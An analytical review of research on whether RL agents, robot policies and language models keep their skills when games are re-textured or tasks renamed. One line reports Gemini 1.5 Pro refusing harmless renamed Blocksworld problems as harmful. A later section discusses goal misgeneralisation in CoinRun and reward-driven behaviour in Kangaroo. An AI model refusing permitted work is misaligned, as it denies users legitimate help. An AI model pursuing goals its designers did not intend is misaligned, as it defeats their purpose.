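A failed repair is harder to interpret, as the same researchers' second experiment shows. *Road Fighter* is a Nintendo racing game whose levels share the same rules but have different backgrounds. An agent that had scored over 10,000 points on level 1 scored 0 on each of the next three levels. Translating their pictures into the style of level 1 raised its scores only part of the way:

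| Level | Score without translation | Score with translation | Frames for translation | Frames for a new agent to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 5,350 | 250,000 | 12.4 million |
| 3 | 0 | 5,350 | 250,000 | 31 million |
| 4 | 0 | 2,050 | 250,000 | 13.6 million |

The agent drove fast, stayed on the road and recovered from collisions, as it had learned to do on level 1. It missed some points because of translation errors. Coloured cars are worth 1,000 points each, but the translator often made them red, like the cars the agent had learned to avoid. At other times the translator left cars out, and the agent crashed into them.

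The levels of *Road Fighter* differ in layout as well as appearance. The road is narrower on level 3 and has sudden turns on level 4, so even a perfect translator might not have restored the full score. The game is therefore a weaker test of re-texturing than *Breakout*, but a more realistic test of whether an old skill is useful in a new setting.

Gamrian and Goldberg recorded the translated agent playing five games on each level, then trained a new network to imitate the recordings before it practised on its own. The new network passed 10,000 points on all three levels in 61% to 88% fewer frames than agents that learned without the recordings.

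### A new picture amounts to a new policy

A theorem explains why a correct translation should restore an agent's play. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, consider an agent that responds only to the current picture. Its actions depend on the picture, and the picture depends on the game's state, so together they determine how likely the agent is to take each action in each state:

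*π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s) = Σ<sub>o</sub> π(a | o) × P<sub>θ</sub>(o | s)*

Here *P<sub>θ</sub>(o | s)* is the probability that drawing style θ shows state *s* as picture *o*. Suppose the trained agent is at the foot of the ladder in the example room, and it presses up with probability 0.9 when the wall is plain and 0.3 when the wall is striped. If the game picks each wall with probability 0.5, the agent presses up with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

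By the theorem, the agent plays exactly like a player who receives the state directly and follows π<sub>θ</sub>. Changing the wall is therefore equivalent to keeping the game the same and replacing the player. With plain walls the player nearly always climbs, and with striped walls it seldom does. If a translator turns every striped picture into the plain picture of the same state, the agent plays like the original player again.

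Cherepanov and colleagues also built a platform game to measure how much different visual changes affect performance. A figure runs to the right and jumps over gaps, and succeeds if it gets far enough before time runs out. The researchers trained a standard convolutional agent on one appearance and tested it on another, using 34 pairs of appearances and ten training runs for each. Random play never succeeds in this game, so retention is the success rate on the new appearance divided by the success rate on the training appearance.

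| What changed | Success on training picture | Success on new picture | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's figure | 76% | 60% | 0.79 |
| Added distracting figures | 81% | 56% | 0.69 |
| Background | 90% | 42% | 0.47 |
| Colour of the level layout | 86% | 32% | 0.37 |
| Lighting | 82% | 16% | 0.20 |
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 83% | 11% | 0.13 |

The figures probably overstate the agent's performance, because the researchers took each run's best result at any point in training, separately for each picture. They also picked the 34 pairs after a trial with the same kind of agent, to include both mild and severe cases, so the averages are weak evidence of how an agent would cope with a typical change.

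A program that always presses right and jump, whatever is on the screen, succeeds 59% of the time. In five of the six groups, the trained agent succeeded less often. Its constant jumping gives the program a far lower total reward, so it isn't a better player overall. But its success rate shows that an unfamiliar picture can be worse for an agent than no picture. With image filters, the agent still covered only about 12% less distance on average, but it rarely got far enough to succeed.

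### Training on many appearances

The main remedy is to vary the picture during training. Suppose the ladder is always brown and is the only brown thing in the example room. An agent that heads for brown things then does as well as one that heads for things with rungs, so training favours neither. If each practice game instead draws the ladder in one of ten colours, including brown, chosen at random, heading for brown works in only about a tenth of the games, while heading for rungs works in all of them. Training then favours heading for rungs, and the agent should lose little of its skill when the ladder appears in an eleventh colour.

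*Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the effect on images of dogs and cats. All the dogs in the training set were bright and all the cats dark, while the test set had dark dogs and bright cats. An ordinary network got 40% of the test images right, worse than guessing, because it relied partly on brightness. The researchers then passed the training images through a small convolutional layer whose weights they repeatedly re-randomised. This scrambled colours and textures but left shapes largely intact, and test accuracy rose to 84%.

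They did the same with *CoinRun*, a platform game in which the player has to reach a coin. Their agents trained on a single level, and the test changed only the background. The ordinary agent succeeded in 100% of attempts with the familiar background but 34.6% with new ones. Adding the random layer, and a training term that rewarded similar internal features for the clean and scrambled pictures, raised success with new backgrounds to 78.1% and kept it at 100% with the old one. Simpler changes to the training pictures helped much less. For example, random shifts in brightness, contrast and saturation gave 43.1% with new backgrounds.

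A little variety in the training backgrounds can be enough if it is the right kind. In Cherepanov and colleagues' platform game, agents trained on a black background succeeded 1% of the time on purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, while agents trained on red, green and blue succeeded 65% of the time. When the backgrounds were photographs, agents trained on one image succeeded 85% of the time on a new image, and agents trained on three showed no measurable loss.

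A broader test varies whole levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. Agents needed practice on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. But layout and appearance vary together in Procgen, so these results don't show how much of the difficulty came from the pictures.

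Variety has a price. Random textures give each state many pictures, so the agent needs extra practice, and training can even fail.

Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, measured this with a simulated robot arm that had to push a cube to a mark. The test scenes had new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions:

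| Training method | Success in training scene | Success in test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No strong changes to the pictures | 76% | 26% |
| Strong random changes to all pictures | 13% | 12% |
| Strong changes to current pictures only | 72% | 48% |

The method in the second row fails because the target in Q-learning depends on the next picture, so random changes to that picture make the target fluctuate. The third method computes the target from the unaltered next picture and trains on both altered and unaltered versions of the current picture.

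The visual changes used in training must also leave the right action the same. Randomly cropping and resizing the picture stopped Cherepanov and colleagues' agent from learning their platform game. They suggest that the agent needs exact screen positions to time its jumps. Covering random patches with random colours did not stop it from learning, and raised its success rate from 6% to 34% when there were distractors that looked like the player's figure. But the patches raised success only from 1% to 3% under a complete shift in hue, so training with one kind of visual change may help little with another.

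Pixel-based agents still have this weakness. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods under seven kinds of visual change that the agents had not seen in training. Several of these agents are model-based, meaning they learn to predict the results of their actions and plan with those predictions. An unfamiliar picture can make such an agent misjudge the current state, and that mistake carries over into every prediction that follows.

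TD-MPC2, a model-based agent, had the lowest average scores: 599 on control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and 40 on robot-arm tasks from Robosuite. VIGOR modifies the same agent by overlaying random images on half of its training pictures and training it to make the same predictions as it would without them. This raised the averages to 778 and 132, the best of the nine. Overlaying images on every picture gave only 48% of VIGOR's performance on the control tasks. Much of the robot-arm gain came from a minority of good results, as the middle half of VIGOR's results there averaged only 59.

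### Robots under new lights and textures

Researchers now run similar tests on robot policies. Many of these are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They start from networks pretrained on large amounts of images and text, then learn from demonstrations of robot tasks.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks like picking up a can of soup. They changed the lighting, the textures of the walls and table, the camera position and four other features. The full benchmark has 10,030 variants. According to *DIVA* (2026), 1,142 of these change the lighting and 1,076 change the background textures. The table shows success rates for five of the policies in the original experiment.

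| Policy | Original | New lighting | New textures | New camera view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 1.1% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 29.4% | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 94.2% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 15.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 16.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 59.7% |

Unlike the *Breakout* agent, the best policies kept most of their skill under new lights and textures. The older OpenVLA lost nearly all of its skill when the lighting changed. A new camera view was harder for all five policies because it moves objects to different parts of the image, so the policy has to work out again where to reach. A new tablecloth doesn't change where the cup appears.

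Part of the robustness to lighting comes from a camera on the robot's wrist, which gives a close view of the object that changes little when the room's lighting does. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's image with black, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. Good results under new lighting therefore don't prove that a policy can interpret the main image under any light.

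More recent models show a similar pattern. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that six models largely coped with changed lighting, but average success was 58% with a new camera view and 60% with changes to the robot. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that the pretrained policy π<sub>0.5</sub> generalised better to visual changes than ACT, which has no vision-language pretraining. The two also differ in design, so pretraining may not be the only reason. Its tests on real robots showed the same trends as its simulations.

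Varied training helps robots too. Fei and colleagues continued training one policy on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes. Its overall benchmark success rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its success with new camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success with changed lighting and textures rose by only two or three percentage points, since the policy already handled over 90% of those cases. The same automated process produced the training and test scenes, so these gains are on new examples of the kinds of change the policy saw in training.

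An option that requires less training is to adapt the policy once the new scene is known, much as the translator did for *Breakout*. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) describes a method that adapts a robot policy to new viewpoints, lighting and textures from one human demonstration per task.

Neither approach covers everything that can go wrong with a robot. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tested nine models on fixed tasks while varying the robot's hardware and set-up. Training on visual changes didn't help with faults that leave the camera image unchanged, such as a controller running at a different rate, which alters the dynamics.

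## How can one tell whether an agent learned the game or a shortcut?

One approach is to make the game easier and check whether the agent still fails. A trained agent's score can fall on a changed game for several reasons. The new version may be harder for any player. The agent may misread the new picture, as the *Breakout* agent seems to have done after someone added a rectangle to its screen. Or it may have relied on a shortcut, a cue that gives the right action in training but isn't what the task depends on.

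Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, point out that most earlier tests made games more complex, so people would have struggled too. They chose changes that should not make a game harder for people. If people play at least as well as before and the agent does far worse, added difficulty is unlikely to be the reason. The agent may still have misidentified what was on the screen, so more evidence is needed to show that it used a shortcut.

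### Editing the console's memory

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so researchers can't edit the rules directly. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that overwrites the console's memory while the game runs. The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory, and researchers have worked out what many of them do.

In *Freeway*, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 re-textures the game by turning every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, so giving them all the same value changes the dynamics: the cars all travel at the same speed.

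Some edits don't last. In *Pong*, cells 21 and 50 both hold the position of the opponent's paddle, but the game rewrites cell 50 at every step, so only an edit to cell 21 moves the paddle.

By 2025, HackAtari offered 224 variants of 33 games. Many of them change rules or layouts, so the tool goes well beyond re-texturing.

### Watching the wrong paddle

In *Pong*, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The agent controls the right paddle and the console controls the left one. The first to 21 points wins. The agent's score is its points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

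The console-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, even while the ball is moving away, so the paddle stays close to the ball's height. An agent can therefore return the ball by copying the height of the opponent's paddle and ignoring the ball.

Suppose the opponent hits the ball at height 40, and the ball reaches the agent's side at height 90. In the ordinary game, the opponent follows the ball to about 90, so an agent that copies the opponent's height ends up in the right place. In one HackAtari variant, the opponent stands still after hitting the ball, because the tool writes its old position back into memory at every step while the ball is moving towards the agent. The opponent stays at 40, and the copying agent waits there while the ball passes at 90.

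The variant should be easier to win, because the opponent starts moving towards the next ball later and the change doesn't hinder a player who watches the ball.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) provides evidence for this shortcut. It describes SCoBots, agents whose decisions people can read because they convert the picture into named quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and choose actions based on them. A decision tree extracted from the *Pong* agent relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The opponent's paddle may be a more reliable cue than the ball, which flickers on the screen.

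An ordinary network has no such tree to inspect, so researchers often use importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the network's choice. These maps don't show how the agent uses each object, so researchers change the game to find out. In *Pong*, for example, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, and an observer could easily conclude that the agent follows the ball even if it doesn't.

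In the 2024 experiments, agents trained with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, averaged 16.0 in ordinary *Pong* and −12.6 against the still opponent. New agents trained against the still opponent averaged 18.1, so the variant can be learned from its images. The ball and paddles look the same in both versions, and only the combinations of their positions are new, so an unfamiliar appearance is unlikely to have caused the failure.

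### Easier for people, harder for agents

Training a new agent on the variant is a valuable control, because a change that makes a game easier for people can make it harder for an agent. The table shows some of the average scores that Delfosse and colleagues reported in 2024. They used three training runs per agent and at least three people per game, so the human scores are rough.

| Variant | Old agent, original game | Old agent, variant | New agent trained on variant | People, original game | People, variant |
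|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*, still opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| *Freeway*, black cars | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| *Boxing*, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| *Kangaroo*, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| *Donkey Kong*, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

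People and new agents both manage the variants in the first three rows, so the old agents' losses come from what they learned in the original game. One-armed *Boxing* is not a simpler game, since people did worse at it too.

In *Kangaroo*, the player guides a mother kangaroo up ladders to rescue her joey, while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. Removing the monkeys and coconuts raised people's scores about fivefold. In the modified game, agents trained on the original scored 0, but so did new agents trained on the modified game.

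Delfosse and colleagues explain that, during training, the agents never received a reward for reaching the end of the level. Punching a monkey earns points, so removing the monkeys also removes a reward that an agent can find by accident. This leaves a sparse-reward problem like the one in *Montezuma's Revenge*. This version is easier for a person who knows that the joey needs rescuing, but harder for an agent that learns only from the score. The score of zero therefore doesn't show that the old agents misunderstood ladders or enemies.

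### Seventeen games

Delfosse and colleagues tested more agents and more people in their 2025 study. They ran six algorithms that learn from pixels: DQN; its successors C51, M-DQN and i-DQN; PPO; and IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects experience on many machines at once. The agents had trained only on the original games, and the researchers tested them on 17 games and 32 variants, although C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games. Every algorithm's overall score fell.

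For the human study, 160 people recruited through the online platform Prolific completed the experiment. The final analysis kept 128 of them, although the paper also gives the number as 134. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded scores, and then played one variant for 15 minutes.

People's average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games tested. They fell slightly on *Bank Heist*, where two police cars replaced two banks, and more clearly on *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the maze changed. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and the other algorithms generally did worse. The table shows scores before and after the change for seven of the games.

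| Variant | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*, player turned red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| *Breakout*, paddle and ball turned red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| *Space Invaders*, shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| *Pong*, still opponent | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
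| *Freeway*, stopped cars | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| *Frostbite*, ice floes still and aligned | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

The study's measure of change is essentially retention minus 1. Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of *Pong*. DQN's change is therefore (−15 + 20.6) ÷ (19 + 20.6) − 1, a loss of about 86%. People's change is (−12.2 + 20.6) ÷ (−15.2 + 20.6) − 1, a gain of about 55%. Yet people still lost heavily to the motionless opponent and finished about 3 points ahead of DQN. The measure compares each player with their own earlier play and doesn't rank players by skill.

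People also had less room to fall, with a score of 8 in *Breakout* against an agent's 391. Practice helped them as well, because everyone played the variant last, after at least 25 minutes on the original. Practice is unlikely to explain the fivefold rise in *Frostbite*, but it could explain all of the small rises in *Boxing*, *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*. A second group that played the original game in all three sessions would have shown how much people improve through practice alone.

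These 15 variants also don't show how often agents fail. Delfosse and colleagues picked them because most agents did badly on them and they expected people to cope. That is a reasonable way to show that such failures exist, but agents would probably do better on a random sample of easy changes.

Scores in two of the games can also mislead. In *Asterix*, the variant replaces the hero with his friend Obelix, and random play's score rises from 219 to 2,063, so the variant appears to give many more points for the same play. People's scores rose fifteenfold, but IMPALA's rose nearly seventyfold. In *Bowling*, IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, but the game still counts among the ten large losses because random play scored 63 on the original and 90 on the variant.

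The colour changes don't show whether the agents used a shortcut or misread the picture. The PPO agents received small greyscale images, so they may have had trouble making out the recoloured objects. Training new agents on the recoloured versions would have shown whether agents could still see the players and balls, as the 2024 experiment did for the black cars in *Freeway*.

Scores in *Freeway* also depended on how the stopped cars were arranged. When the cars stopped in one arrangement, PPO scored 8 and IMPALA scored 35. When they stopped at the edge of the screen, PPO scored 39 and IMPALA scored 11. Both arrangements remove the traffic, so whether an agent had learned to cross an empty road can't by itself explain the difference in its scores.

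### Giving the agent a list of objects

An agent that receives objects instead of pixels can't misread a new colour. Delfosse and colleagues tested several such agents, all trained with PPO. One received a separate map for each kind of object, which would make swapped textures harmless for a convolutional network. Another received a list of the objects' types, positions and sizes, and a third was a SCoBots agent.

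| Variant | Separate maps | Object list | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*, player turned red | 97 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| *Breakout*, paddle and ball turned red | 371 → 390 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| *Pong*, still opponent | 19 → 17 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |
| *Freeway*, stopped cars | 33 → 19 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| *Frostbite*, ice floes still and aligned | 278 → 28 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |

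The colour changes had almost no effect, as one would expect, because these inputs leave out colour. Most rule changes still caused large losses, although SCoBots lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

The object-list agent's result in *Pong* is the best evidence in the study for a shortcut. This agent received the ball's position as numbers, so neither flicker nor an unfamiliar picture can explain the fall in its score from 19 to −20. It must have learned to depend on something other than the ball's position, most likely the opponent's paddle.

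*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) suggests that part of the trouble is how such lists describe positions. Most measure them from a fixed corner of the screen. Suppose Asterix is at (1, 0) and a cauldron he should collect is at (1, 5), five steps to his right. If he is at (3, 4) and the cauldron is at (3, 9), he should make the same move, but the agent receives different numbers and has to learn the response again. Subtracting Asterix's position from the cauldron's gives (0, 5) in both cases.

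The researchers trained two kinds of network with each type of position and tested them on ten HackAtari variants. The networks lost 30% and 62% of their performance when positions were measured from the corner, compared with 4% and 7% when they were measured from the player.

The study also shifted the whole picture slightly without changing the game. An agent that learned from pixels lost 88% of its performance, and the two networks given screen positions lost 50% and 44%. When the positions were given relative to the player instead, the networks lost at most 5%, because the shift moved the player and the cauldron by the same amount.

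On the ten HackAtari variants, however, the pixel agent lost only 7%, which seems to contradict the 2025 results. The choice of variants probably explains much of the difference, because six of the ten weren't in the earlier study. In *Pong*, the chosen variant only removes the opponent from the list of objects, so the pixel agent was playing the ordinary game. The average also leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, which can hide a few total failures.

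### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also keep its skill but use it for the wrong purpose, as Langosco and colleagues (2022) showed in *CoinRun*. During training, the coin that the player has to reach was always at the end of the level. Delfosse and colleagues recount that when Langosco's team moved the coin, the agents still ran to the end.

In training, going to the coin and going to the end of the level required the same actions and earned the same reward, so the score did not favour the intended goal. The agent could still find its way through the level, but it had learned to head for the wrong place, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

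In *Pong*, by contrast, the agent can no longer return the ball, because the cue it used to decide where to move no longer works. It has lost a skill, and there is no sign that it is now pursuing a different goal.

One can't tell from a score of 0 whether an agent has the wrong goal or has lost its skill, so the experimenter has to record what the agent does. In *CoinRun*, one could count how often the agent reaches the end and how often it reaches the coin. An agent that often reaches the end without the coin has the wrong goal, while one that keeps falling into pits has lost its skill. In *Kangaroo* without monkeys, one would need to check whether the agent still climbs and dodges competently or just stands in a corner.

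### "Misaligned" agents and human intelligence

Delfosse and colleagues call all these agents "misaligned", meaning that they choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the word usually means that a system pursues goals its designers didn't intend. The *CoinRun* agents fit that meaning, but the *Pong* agent pursued the intended goal of winning points and learned an unreliable way to do it.

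*Kangaroo* has a different problem, which is that the score is used as a stand-in for rescuing the joey. The researchers describe agents that favour fighting enemies over the rescue, and call this a mismatch with human goals. But the game awards points for punching monkeys, so these agents did what their reward encouraged. A different reward could help, though more varied practice might not. In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues suggested giving a smaller reward for punches and a larger one for reaching the joey.

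The paper's title also claims more than the experiments can show. A footnote on the first page defines "intelligence" as the ability to adapt to simplified versions of tasks that involve relations between objects. The study supports a claim about that ability in agents that had each trained on one version of one game, while the people tested had a lifetime of other experience. Even by this narrow standard, the agents differed a good deal, and IMPALA's average on the variants stayed above that of expert human players.

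The researchers acknowledge that Atari games are stylised, so the results may not carry over to more realistic settings. They also note that future agents could be tuned to HackAtari's particular variants, which would make the test less informative, and that the variants have no common scale of difficulty, which makes it hard to judge how serious a given drop in performance is.

### *Montezuma's Revenge* and a newer toolkit

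HackAtari includes six types of change to *Montezuma's Revenge*. Three select a different level, and the other three randomise the starting position, randomise the items or give the player a full set of items. None changes only the graphics, and the 2025 study didn't test agents on any of them.

*JAXtari*, a later toolkit (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a re-textured version. It rebuilds more than 45 Atari games in code that researchers can edit directly, so they can make changes that were impossible through the console's memory, such as moving the ladders in *Kangaroo*. Every game also has replacement graphics that turn the objects into single-colour rectangles without changing the mechanics. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, this is close to how Dubey and colleagues masked semantics in their own platform game.

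The researchers trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, and then tested them on changed versions. The agents performed worse on most of these, and in several games new graphics alone made them fail. The researchers acknowledge that some changes alter the objective or the best strategy, and they recommend reporting visual, rule and reward changes separately.

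The toolkit's 13 listed changes to *Montezuma's Revenge* include removing the enemies, lighting the dark rooms and preventing damage from falls. But the game is still very hard for standard agents such as PPO to learn, so they have little skill to lose when it is changed. A more informative test would start with an agent that has mastered the ordinary game, like Mhammedi and Cohan's, and replace the keys, ladders and skulls with rectangles.

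## Do agents with pretrained knowledge depend on familiar appearances, as people do?

Many pretrained agents depend on familiar appearances, although the strongest recent models do so much less than the models of 2024 did. The agent in the 2018 study started with no knowledge of keys or ladders, so new textures could not make that knowledge useless. A model pretrained on text and images starts out more like a person, because it has processed many pictures and descriptions of keys that open doors. That knowledge may stop helping when the key becomes a coloured block, or when a random string replaces the word "key".

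The relabelling argument assumes that an agent starts with the same values for both versions of the game. A pretrained model that already favours fetching keys starts with different values for each, so the argument fails for it as it does for people.

### Re-texturing the game for a helper

The closest follow-up to the 2018 experiment changes the images shown to a pretrained helper model, but not the learning agent's own input. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026) trained RL agents on tasks such as *DoorKey*, where a figure on a grid must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents received the game's state directly instead of a picture.

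Agents such as DQN store their past moves in a replay buffer and train on samples from it, often reusing the same move many times. The simplest method is to sample at random. Prioritised experience replay more often samples moves with a large prediction error, which is the gap between the agent's estimate for a move and the target that training shifts the estimate towards. Prediction error is a poor guide when rewards are sparse. Picking up the key earns nothing, so early in training it causes little error, while aimless wandering may cause more.

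Sharony and colleagues added a vision-language model, a pretrained network that takes in images and text. It receives clips of 32 frames and a general question about whether the clip shows success, with no description of the particular task. The clip scores 1 if the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no", and 0 otherwise. Apart from some smaller adjustments, the priority of each move in the clip is then:

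*priority = score × size of the prediction error*

Suppose one clip shows the figure picking up the key, with an error of 0.1, and another shows it wandering, with an error of 0.4. Ordinary prioritised replay samples the wandering clip more often. If the model outputs "yes" for the first clip and "no" for the second, their priorities become 0.1 and 0, so the agent trains on the clip of picking up the key. From halfway through training, the agent draws half its samples by priority and half at random, which limits the harm from wrong outputs.

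On the largest *DoorKey* grid, the average success rate of DQN agents peaked at 100% with this helper, 80% with ordinary prioritised replay and 24% with random sampling. In one episode that the researchers examined closely, the helper gave high scores from the start of training to events such as picking up the key. The agent's own estimates reflected the value of those events only after much more training.

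The researchers then used Dubey and colleagues' method to test whether the helper relied on what the objects looked like. In a misleading version, they swapped the objects' pictures, so that keys looked like lava and doors like boxes. In an abstract version, they replaced the objects with high-contrast patterns. Only the vision-language model received the altered pictures, while the game and the agent's own input stayed the same.

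Both versions slowed learning and lowered the final success rate. With abstract textures, the agents did no better than with ordinary prioritised replay. This may be because the helper can no longer tell the two clips apart. Under the formula, if it answers "yes" to both, the priorities return to 0.1 and 0.4, as if there were no helper. If it answers "no" to both, the priorities are equal and the choice between them is random.

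This design avoids one weakness of the 2018 study because the learner never receives the picture, so a busier one can't slow it down. The helper may still have had trouble making out the abstract patterns. Such trouble is less likely to explain the results for the misleading version, because lava and boxes are ordinary objects in these games and should be about as easy to see as keys.

The helper probably made many mistakes on the new pictures. In a separate test with the ordinary pictures, Sharony and colleagues deliberately moved some of the helper's "yes" labels to the wrong clips. Agents succeeded 100% of the time when a quarter of those labels were wrong, but only 40% when half were.

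### One problem in two wordings

Words can be changed in the same way as pictures. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but replaces the names of actions and facts with unrelated words.

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, print a small example in both wordings. Block C is on block A, and blocks A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on C and B on A. The same six steps solve both versions:

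| Step | Ordinary wording | Renamed wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 4 | Stack A on C | Overcome A from C |
| 5 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 6 | Stack B on A | Overcome B from A |

The facts have new names too. "Craves" means "is on top of", "planet" means "is on the table", and "province" means nothing is on the block. "Harmony" means the hand is empty, and "pain" means it is holding the block. The renamed goal is that A craves C and B craves A.

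In the ordinary version, most people can see at once that C has to come off A first. In the renamed version, a solver has to work this out from the listed rules:

1. Only "overcome" can make A crave C. It requires pain A and province C.
2. "Attack A" produces pain A, but it requires province A, planet A and harmony. Province A is missing at the start.
3. "Feast C from A" produces province A. It also ends harmony.
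4. "Succumb C" restores harmony and leaves C ready for the next block.
5. The solver can now attack A and overcome A from C, then do the same with B and A.

The renamed prompt states every rule, so no information about the problem is missing. Classical planners, programs that search for a valid sequence of actions, use the names only as labels, so renaming does not affect them. Similarly, one-for-one re-texturing does not affect a learner that uses a table.

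The renaming made a large difference to the language models of 2024. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave models 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model on the original wording, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. The best on the renamed version, GPT-4, solved 4.3%. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the renamed problems on the grounds that doing so would be harmful, perhaps because of words such as "attack" and "pain".

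OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before answering, did far better. It solved 97.8% of the original problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones, and its average time per problem rose from 40 to 83 seconds. When the researchers replaced the names with random strings, it solved 37.3% and averaged 111 seconds per problem. They had also switched from plain English to a formal notation, so the names may not account for all of the further drop.

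### Newer models lose less

The gap has since narrowed a great deal. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, later updated with newer models, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new tasks for each of eight kinds of planning problem, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They also made an altered version of the tasks, replacing every name with a random string. A separate program checked all the plans. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

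| System | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss is small enough that chance could explain part of it. On Transport problems, it solved four more tasks with random strings than with ordinary names, and Gemini 3 Pro did the same in Blocksworld. Random strings are unlikely to make a task easier, so these gains give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance.

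The number of solved tasks also doesn't show how much extra effort the changes require. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. People in the 2018 study usually finished the altered games too, but took longer. A model with a token limit may fail at a problem it could have solved with more tokens.

Mathematical proofs show a similar pattern. The *Natural Number Game* asks players to prove facts about addition and multiplication from a few basic axioms. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) scrambled the names in the game's 68 problems to varying degrees, up to completely random strings, and tested five models. All five took significantly longer to answer. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became significantly less accurate, while the accuracy of three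 reasoning models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2) did not change significantly.

Li concludes that the reasoning models maintained the same accuracy, but the test cannot establish this. As with the 2018 agent, a non-significant difference could still be real, and GPT-5's p-value of 0.086 was not far above the usual cutoff. The longer times may not come entirely from harder reasoning either, because random strings usually take more tokens to read and write than familiar words.

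Renaming still clearly lowers models' scores on other problems. Linguistics Olympiad problems ask the solver to work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) respelled the words in such problems while preserving the reasoning needed to solve them. The best models' scores fell by about a fifth, from about 0.59 to 0.48.

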